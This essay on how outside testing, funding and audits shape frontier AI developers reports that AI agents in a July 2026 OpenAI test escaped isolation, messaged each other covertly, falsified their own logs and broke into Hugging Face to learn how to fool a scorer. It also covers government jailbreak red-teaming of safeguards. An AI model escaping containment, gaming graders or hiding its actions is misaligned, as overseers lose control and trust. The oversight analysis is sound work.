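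Hubinger was right that a concrete text would spread further. Within about two years, the idea had gone from one company's policy to binding law in two of the largest US states and a code backed by EU law. Frameworks have also affected companies' decisions. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic says it developed better filters against weapons-related requests because it needed to comply with its own policy. Neither company would find it easy to release a frontier model today without publishing any account of its dangerous capabilities.

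But critics were right that the companies would keep a lot of discretion. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation company Apollo Research, collected complaints that the frameworks were too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Companies can also change their own deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, poorer testing. That may be a good reason, but if an outside rule had set the limit, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone else to change it.

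It's harder to show that the frameworks kept stricter laws from passing. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic asked legislators to drop provisions that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom's stated objection did not depend on the companies' policies. Without those policies, California might have passed a stronger law in 2025, or it might equally have passed none. But when the stricter bill failed, legislators could copy the milder frameworks, and they copied the commitments to publish and test more readily than the commitment to halt.

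California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, required Anthropic to have a framework and follow it, but not to keep its general promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect. METR's research therefore helped create a standard mainly for testing and disclosure. Except under the EU code, whether a company must stop when its protections are inadequate still depends largely on the company.

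In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would take effect earlier than most current rules, which concentrate on release. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is acceptably safe, but OpenAI is still writing the framework for them. Pistillo had urged companies to build safety cases into their frameworks about twenty months earlier. In November, OpenAI proposed shared industry standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

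## Government money: the UK AI Security Institute and its grants

The British government employs people who try to defeat AI developers' protections, so it doesn't have to take the developers' word that these work. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Public money pays for external research through the salaries of these government testers and through AISI's grants to universities, businesses and nonprofits.

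AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said it planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that US testing expanded to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

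### Access inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI described this work on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company gave AISI to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for CAISI and AISI.

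| Kind of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before launch | Prototypes not yet public | Several early versions |
| Models with protections removed | Versions with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known flaws and detailed content rules |
| View of the monitoring | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | The scores its detection software gave each attempt |
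| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact in critical phases |

OpenAI gave AISI's testers access that a real attacker would not have. It switched off its system for banning accounts so they could continue after attempts that might have got an ordinary user banned. They could also turn off some protections to examine the others separately. According to OpenAI, AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user without this access to find.

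In return, AISI and CAISI could offer companies national security expertise, and Anthropic said it valued their knowledge of intelligence analysis and cyberattacks. Government testers may also find it easier than universities to assure a company that they will keep its secrets.

### Flaws reported and fixed

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for a weakness and reported it privately, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the software that detects dangerous requests.

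OpenAI first treated a product as "High" risk for biology that July, so AISI was testing the safeguards that this classification required. AISI's reports pass the decision test because OpenAI links specific changes to specific findings. It's less clear what OpenAI would have missed without AISI, since the company's other testers, internal and external, spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards and might have found some of the same flaws.

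CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. CAISI had received early access to the product but did this testing on the released version, so some customers may have been exposed before the fix.

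Anthropic gave both institutes its safety classifiers, a central part of the ASL-3 protections, before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched several. One finding led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. The restructuring is better evidence of influence than the number of patches, since a company wouldn't rebuild a working system just to please a government.

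Nearly all these details come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had in-depth access, but refers readers to the two companies' posts for the findings. So does NIST, which credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so the fixes are probably real. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and outsiders can't tell how serious the others were or whether any remained.

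### Ten minutes against seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long it took an expert to find a universal jailbreak in each of two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

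For the first system, the expert found and used a publicly known weakness, but for the second, AISI had to develop a new attack. A developer could therefore improve its result greatly by fixing publicly known weaknesses, even if developing a new attack would have taken just as long on the older system.

AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. It also found large differences between companies' systems released at about the same time. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours. If the two systems came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference would reflect how much each company spends on safeguards rather than six months of progress. The UK government still described the result of these two tests as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which makes it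 sound like a general trend.

The comparison covers only biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful requests. It saw less progress on open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

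Seven hours is not long for a determined group with an expert, but AISI expects novices would need far longer. OpenAI says that by the end of AISI's tests of its products, developing such an attack set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned the account. The seven-hour figure therefore understates the protection of a system whose developer watches for suspicious accounts and acts quickly.

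AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its own testing is part of those efforts, but AISI doesn't estimate how much it contributed. AISI also has evidence that more capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. If safeguards depend mainly on how much work a company puts into them, outside testers can help by showing the company where that work is needed.

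### Grants for hospitals, courts and factories

In May 2024, the UK government offered up to £8.5 million through AISI's first grant programme for research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns how society and its institutions can cope with AI (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The programme could, for example, fund research on how to stop fake images from spreading on social media, rather than how to stop a model from making them.

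More than 300 teams applied, and 20 received grants of up to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The awards totalled at most £4 million, less than half the amount on offer. The government had said the most promising projects could receive more money later.

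Most of the projects concern people who use AI. One studies the oversight of language models in hospitals, another the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and a third the effect of AI on the skills of people who operate machines. A few are closer to frontier developers' work, such as an Oxford project on testing agents that control a computer's operating system. Regulators and employers are therefore the most likely users of the findings, and a successful project might do a lot of good without changing any developer's practices.

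The findings of at least one project could readily enter official guidance if they prove useful, because its team includes the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The project studies how to use AI safely in high-hazard industries. AISI expected the 20 projects to produce findings over 12 months, and has since closed the programme to new applications.

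In March 2025 AISI opened a Challenge Fund for researchers worldwide, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). This requirement addresses the worry that a grant may only change who pays for the work. The fund's planned timetable is about eight to ten weeks from first application to decision, much faster than the AI Safety Fund's first open call, though teams may have waited longer in practice.

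### The Alignment Project

AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend and to remain under human control). AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by the time AISI announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Much of this money comes from philanthropic funds and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The backers also include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what AISI raised after the launch. AISI doesn't give figures for the other companies. Three of the AI Safety Fund's four corporate founders have also backed this programme, but because a government institute runs it, they have less control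 over choosing projects than the Frontier Model Forum's board could have.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged each on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About one in 13 applicants received a grant. The number of applications supports an assumption behind the companies' claim, that lack of money holds outside researchers back, but it doesn't show how many rejected projects were worth funding.

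The projects range widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems. A Stanford team is testing a training method designed to make its results easier to predict.

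Uptake will be easier to trace for some of these projects than for others. If the Stanford method works on large models, a developer could adopt it and mention it in a technical report. The economists' work might shape how people at a company think about a problem without anyone citing it. AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but late 2026 is too soon to judge even the first round by its effect on developers. Developers can fix a flaw within a day of testers reporting it, but a new training method may need years of further work before anyone risks an expensive training run on it.

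### A shared format for test results

CAISI has adopted a standard format for recording the results of AI tests, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The EvalEval Coalition created the format. The coalition has about 400 members and is hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers used different settings, which is a serious problem when they don't record them. SecureBio's virology test causes similar confusion because it has two versions. The format solves this by putting the test conditions for every result in the same places, so readers can see whether two scores are comparable.

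Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave the coalition $63,000 from a private fund, less than a fifth of the AI Safety Fund's average first-round grant. The money pays for a public dashboard where officials and researchers can compare results in this format. CAISI had adopted the format before the grant, so the grant can't explain that decision. The case suggests that research spreads easily when it saves the adopter work. A government tester needs some way to record results, and using this format doesn't require a company to delay a product or reveal a secret.

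Private donors also pay for work that government testers lack the staff to do. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that is developing manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which chose to fund FAR.AI, but if it is right, the finding led Google to change Gemini.

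### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The British government told the Financial Times that AISI and Anthropic were still working closely together (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

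Anthropic's reasons for its decision on Mythos 5.1 are unclear. It let AISI test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though it had restricted that model to selected US organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) acknowledges that during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, models including Mythos 5 acted without permission against people outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity tests. That may have influenced its decision, but no public evidence confirms it.

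Later that month, the US government asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US officials had tested them, according to press reports cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The US government had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

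The restriction was short, but the companies had already launched the models on 22 September. AISI can still find flaws after a release, but by then customers are using the product and the developer has lost its best chance to change the safeguards before release. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so its standing with companies depends on being useful to them and on good relations with Washington.

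Domestic politics can also change the institute's work. In February 2025 the British government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, told Fortune (2025) that ministers no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge wrote that political support for AISI had weakened. Founders Pledge was paying $100,000 for a campaign to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, which gave it a reason to stress the danger, though it presumably also believed the danger was real.

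### A framework few people have read

AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests because some secrecy makes this kind of testing safer. But the same habits of secrecy can lead governments to hide the rules they use to review models, as happened in the United States.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a meeting on 4 August where Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others discussed a draft. Companies that volunteer would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The White House said it had no plans to publish the text. It finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

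In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The uncertainty about sharing directly affects AISI. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had reported that the framework would leave out open models. If so, the review does not cover the models whose safeguards AISI found hardest to make effective.

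Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

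The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the process voluntary "in name only". Events in June partly support this. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before making them available again. No university or nonprofit could have forced such a delay. But a government can also use that power to favour one company over another, and secret criteria make this harder to detect.

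The framework may be the most important use yet of publicly funded testing, or it may owe little to CAISI's research. Outsiders can't apply the citation test to find out, because they can't read the text. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), most of the people who have seen the framework are employees of large companies, which gives those companies a head start in preparing for reviews. The government could publish which models qualify, how long a review takes and who decides, without revealing any test questions. Smaller developers could then follow the same rules, and outside researchers could point out dangers that the reviews overlook.

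## The investigation inside OpenAI and the turn to outside auditors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and said so publicly the next day.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a government review of models awaiting release would not have covered it. OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices to help explain what the agents had done.

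### Six days on the premises

On 28 July METR, the nonprofit that first proposed scaling policies, described how outsiders could investigate an incident of this kind. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, began work that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Four weeks later they published their findings and the terms they had worked under (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

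They had planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. That is more than the AI Safety Fund's average first-round grant.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last, and the other six closely resembled questions METR had proposed. The team agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of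 the break-in, or the company's own investigation and repairs.

On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. On the third visit, eleven days before publication, OpenAI gave them their most complete set, 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They had thought a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage of some project, but on this visit they learned that it usually referred to one agent, which had organised much of the others' work.

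To check that the new set was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing a small part of an agent's activity.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not notice for some time. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra told Axios that the team did not think the model had deceived them but could not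 confirm this.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers can't check this, but the statement gave the team some leverage. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention the cut, they could have said so at the top of the report.

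### Two reports on one day

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's account covers a much longer period and is often unflattering. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July response did not understand the significance of the agents'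 messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

OpenAI also conceded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). At the time, it was already running similar monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

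Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the team found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Logs alone may therefore be unreliable evidence when investigating later incidents.

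Their most useful finding was that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers to the test. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face for the answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of starting to communicate.

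Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted the answers, but an agent that wants to deceive whoever marks its work has a reason to attack any system that might help it do so. Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to rely on stronger barriers against agents that will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's post also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, though it gives more weight to their search for solutions. Since OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, it's hard to tell whether OpenAI or the outside assessors noticed this preoccupation first.

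OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some of the 198 may have no solution. OpenAI concluded that agents with a lot of computing time and no acceptable way to give up had turned to riskier methods.

OpenAI itself disclosed the facts that most embarrassed it. The independent report could hardly have included them, because the missed warnings fell outside the dates or the seven questions it covered. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, although OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published in July, contained more technical evidence.

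### Independence on OpenAI's terms

Critics said nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could edit the result. It could also decline to invite METR next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, which doesn't need an airline's permission to start.

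The most damaging restriction was the date range, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the team read was from 7 July or later. OpenAI said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal system and ended with the last serious attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were not allowed to confirm the starting point. The period also left out the next six days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster.

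Some of the other complaints are weaker. The team couldn't run experiments on the research model that drove the attack, but OpenAI says it had closed the model to its own researchers as well. OpenAI also invited the investigators back to fix gaps they had complained about, which a company trying to hide things probably would not have done. Wijk and colleagues, who spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth, describe the staff as forthcoming and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

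However, the investigators also admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. OpenAI had commented on emphasis and tone as well as on secrets, and the investigators made some edits in response. They stand by their claims and conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher, and no redaction statement covers what they decided to soften. METR and Redwood depend mainly on donors for funding, so the pressure came from their need for access, not from money.

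The findings about the agents deserve a good deal of trust because the team saw raw material, tested how complete it was and published a long list of its own errors and doubts. The report offers no comparable assurance about how OpenAI managed the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

| Change | Timing |
|---|---|
| Locked away the research model behind most of the attack | Before the report |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Before the report |
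| Required monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests | Before the report |
| Isolated test systems more strictly and cut their internet access | Partly done when the report appeared |
| Trained agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible | Under way when the report appeared |
| Set rules on who must respond to misbehaving agents and who can halt a test | In preparation when the report appeared |
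| Signed agreements with four embedded assessors | Nearly three months after the report |

No public source describes any of these changes as a response to the outside report. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's fixes, and OpenAI says many of its new training methods were in development well before the incident. The report also did not delay OpenAI's largest planned training run, which restarted two days after publication.

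The publication date is a late starting point, though, because OpenAI had private drafts from early August and could have acted on them while planning its response. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible fits the outside findings particularly well, but fits OpenAI's own figures on unsolved tasks equally well. The report passes the timing test for a few changes but, on present evidence, fails the decision test. Crediting it with more would require seeing the drafts.

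### Evaluators who stay

The two largest changes in access came in the autumn, and METR was involved in both. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

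In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four groups are embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This was a large improvement for METR over August. An evaluator already inside when something goes wrong doesn't have to negotiate a visit, and may notice warnings like those OpenAI's staff missed in May and June. However, METR is less independent than a bank examiner. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because the law put them there, whereas Anthropic chose METR and presumably can end the arrangement.

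Long stays also create a security problem, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses for auditors on a company's staff. Auditors can give better assurance if they see technical material such as logs and code, but every extra person with access is a security risk. Companies can reduce that risk by using their own people, who are somewhat less independent. An embedded assessor is a compromise between security and independence. OpenAI's limit on quoting raw reasoning in August suggests how the trade-off works in practice, since the investigators could read the material but the public could read only a little of it.

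### A standards body without a regulator

Meanwhile, the companies were planning a body to set common standards. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

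Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

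FINRA works because US law makes most brokers join it and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead without one. Nobody has yet said what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules.

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, since testing on this scale needs expensive computing and sought-after staff. That is a fair point about cost, but a few companies could then be paying for the body that certifies the auditors they hire. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in keeping them from writing the rules, but the worry is reasonable, because a testing standard that only the richest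 companies can afford to meet would protect their market even if it did not protect the public.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement with the heads of leading AI companies. He called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

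*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the accord's signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, although both have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, a team inside the company to monitor them, independent audits and oversight by the company's board (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

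The layers had no deadlines for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to some. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

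The promise about boards is weaker, in that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement also describes the controls as a way to keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". This fits what happened to Hugging Face, though the White House may have had other incidents in mind as well.

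A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear who is qualified to do the work. Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai stands to gain from strict entry requirements, but someone does have to set them. The companies' planned standards body might do so, but its timetable means it could open after the companies have chosen their auditors. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

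The terms agreed so far differ a good deal:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Four assessors at OpenAI, November | Auditors under the accord, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days, with data supplied by OpenAI | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Inside the company, by agreement | Not set by the deadlines |
| Scope | Seven questions, fixed dates | Continuing, not tied to one incident | Agreed with each assessor | "Model safety" |
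| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow redactions | Confidential information | Not set by the deadlines |
| Publication | Public report | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request delays | Not set by the deadlines |
| Enforcement | None | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, with review by a board committee |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to give outsiders the most freedom, while the accord covers the most companies. An accord auditor could in principle get terms as good as METR's, but each company will negotiate with an auditor it chooses and pays, and has little reason to offer better terms than its rivals do.

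Brundage and colleagues had already called for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", with four levels of assurance. They also want audits to cover systems that a company uses only internally. The July attack supports this, because an auditor who examined only the products on sale would never have seen the model that caused most of the trouble.

The accord marks a change in what the industry will promise. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said its members could use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims or add expertise (Frontier Model Forum, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Sixteen months later, four of the six companies on its board had agreed to hire an outside auditor by a fixed date.

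### What the report added to the incident

Much of this would probably have happened even if METR and Redwood had never visited OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI described the agents' secret messages at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the outside report. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI would have had to improve its isolation and monitoring anyway.

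The proposals for auditors and a standards body also came first. Brundage and colleagues published theirs in January, and Hassabis made his in July. By September the companies and the White House were under plenty of other pressure. Two researchers who had left leading developers warned publicly that AI could kill people on a vast scale, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In mid-September Trump was still dismissing such warnings as "hoaxes". Any of these may have done more to produce the accord than the 91-page report on the agents' behavior during one week.

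The investigation is more likely to have influenced the access agreements. It showed that outsiders could start work within a day, handle a company's secrets and publish something useful within a month. It also put the terms on record, including those that had caused trouble, so that METR and others could ask for better ones. Anthropic's narrower right to redact and OpenAI's move to standing assessors address weaknesses that the August report had exposed. The timing is consistent with the investigation having influenced these changes, though both companies may already have planned them.

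The finding about motive is harder to replace, because OpenAI had less reason than an outsider to dwell on how determined its agents were to deceive the scorer. It also makes the new auditors' job harder, because they could confirm that a company has sealed its test systems and turned on its monitors, yet miss that its training rewards agents for fooling whoever checks their work. Cotra told Axios that the solution is "rules of the road" that somebody enforces uniformly and fairly. Neither the accord nor the planned standards body provides that yet.

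## Researchers without an invitation: access and flaw reporting

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. Most outsiders who study frontier models have no invitation. They open an account, pay for their queries and accept terms of service that may forbid the tests they want to run. Many of the AI Safety Fund's first grantees, who could study only publicly available models, were probably in this position.

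Outsiders can learn a lot from released models. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four of them. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers had usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show customers whether a rival's are better. But unlike most researchers, FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers and knows people who work there.

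### What a grant can't buy

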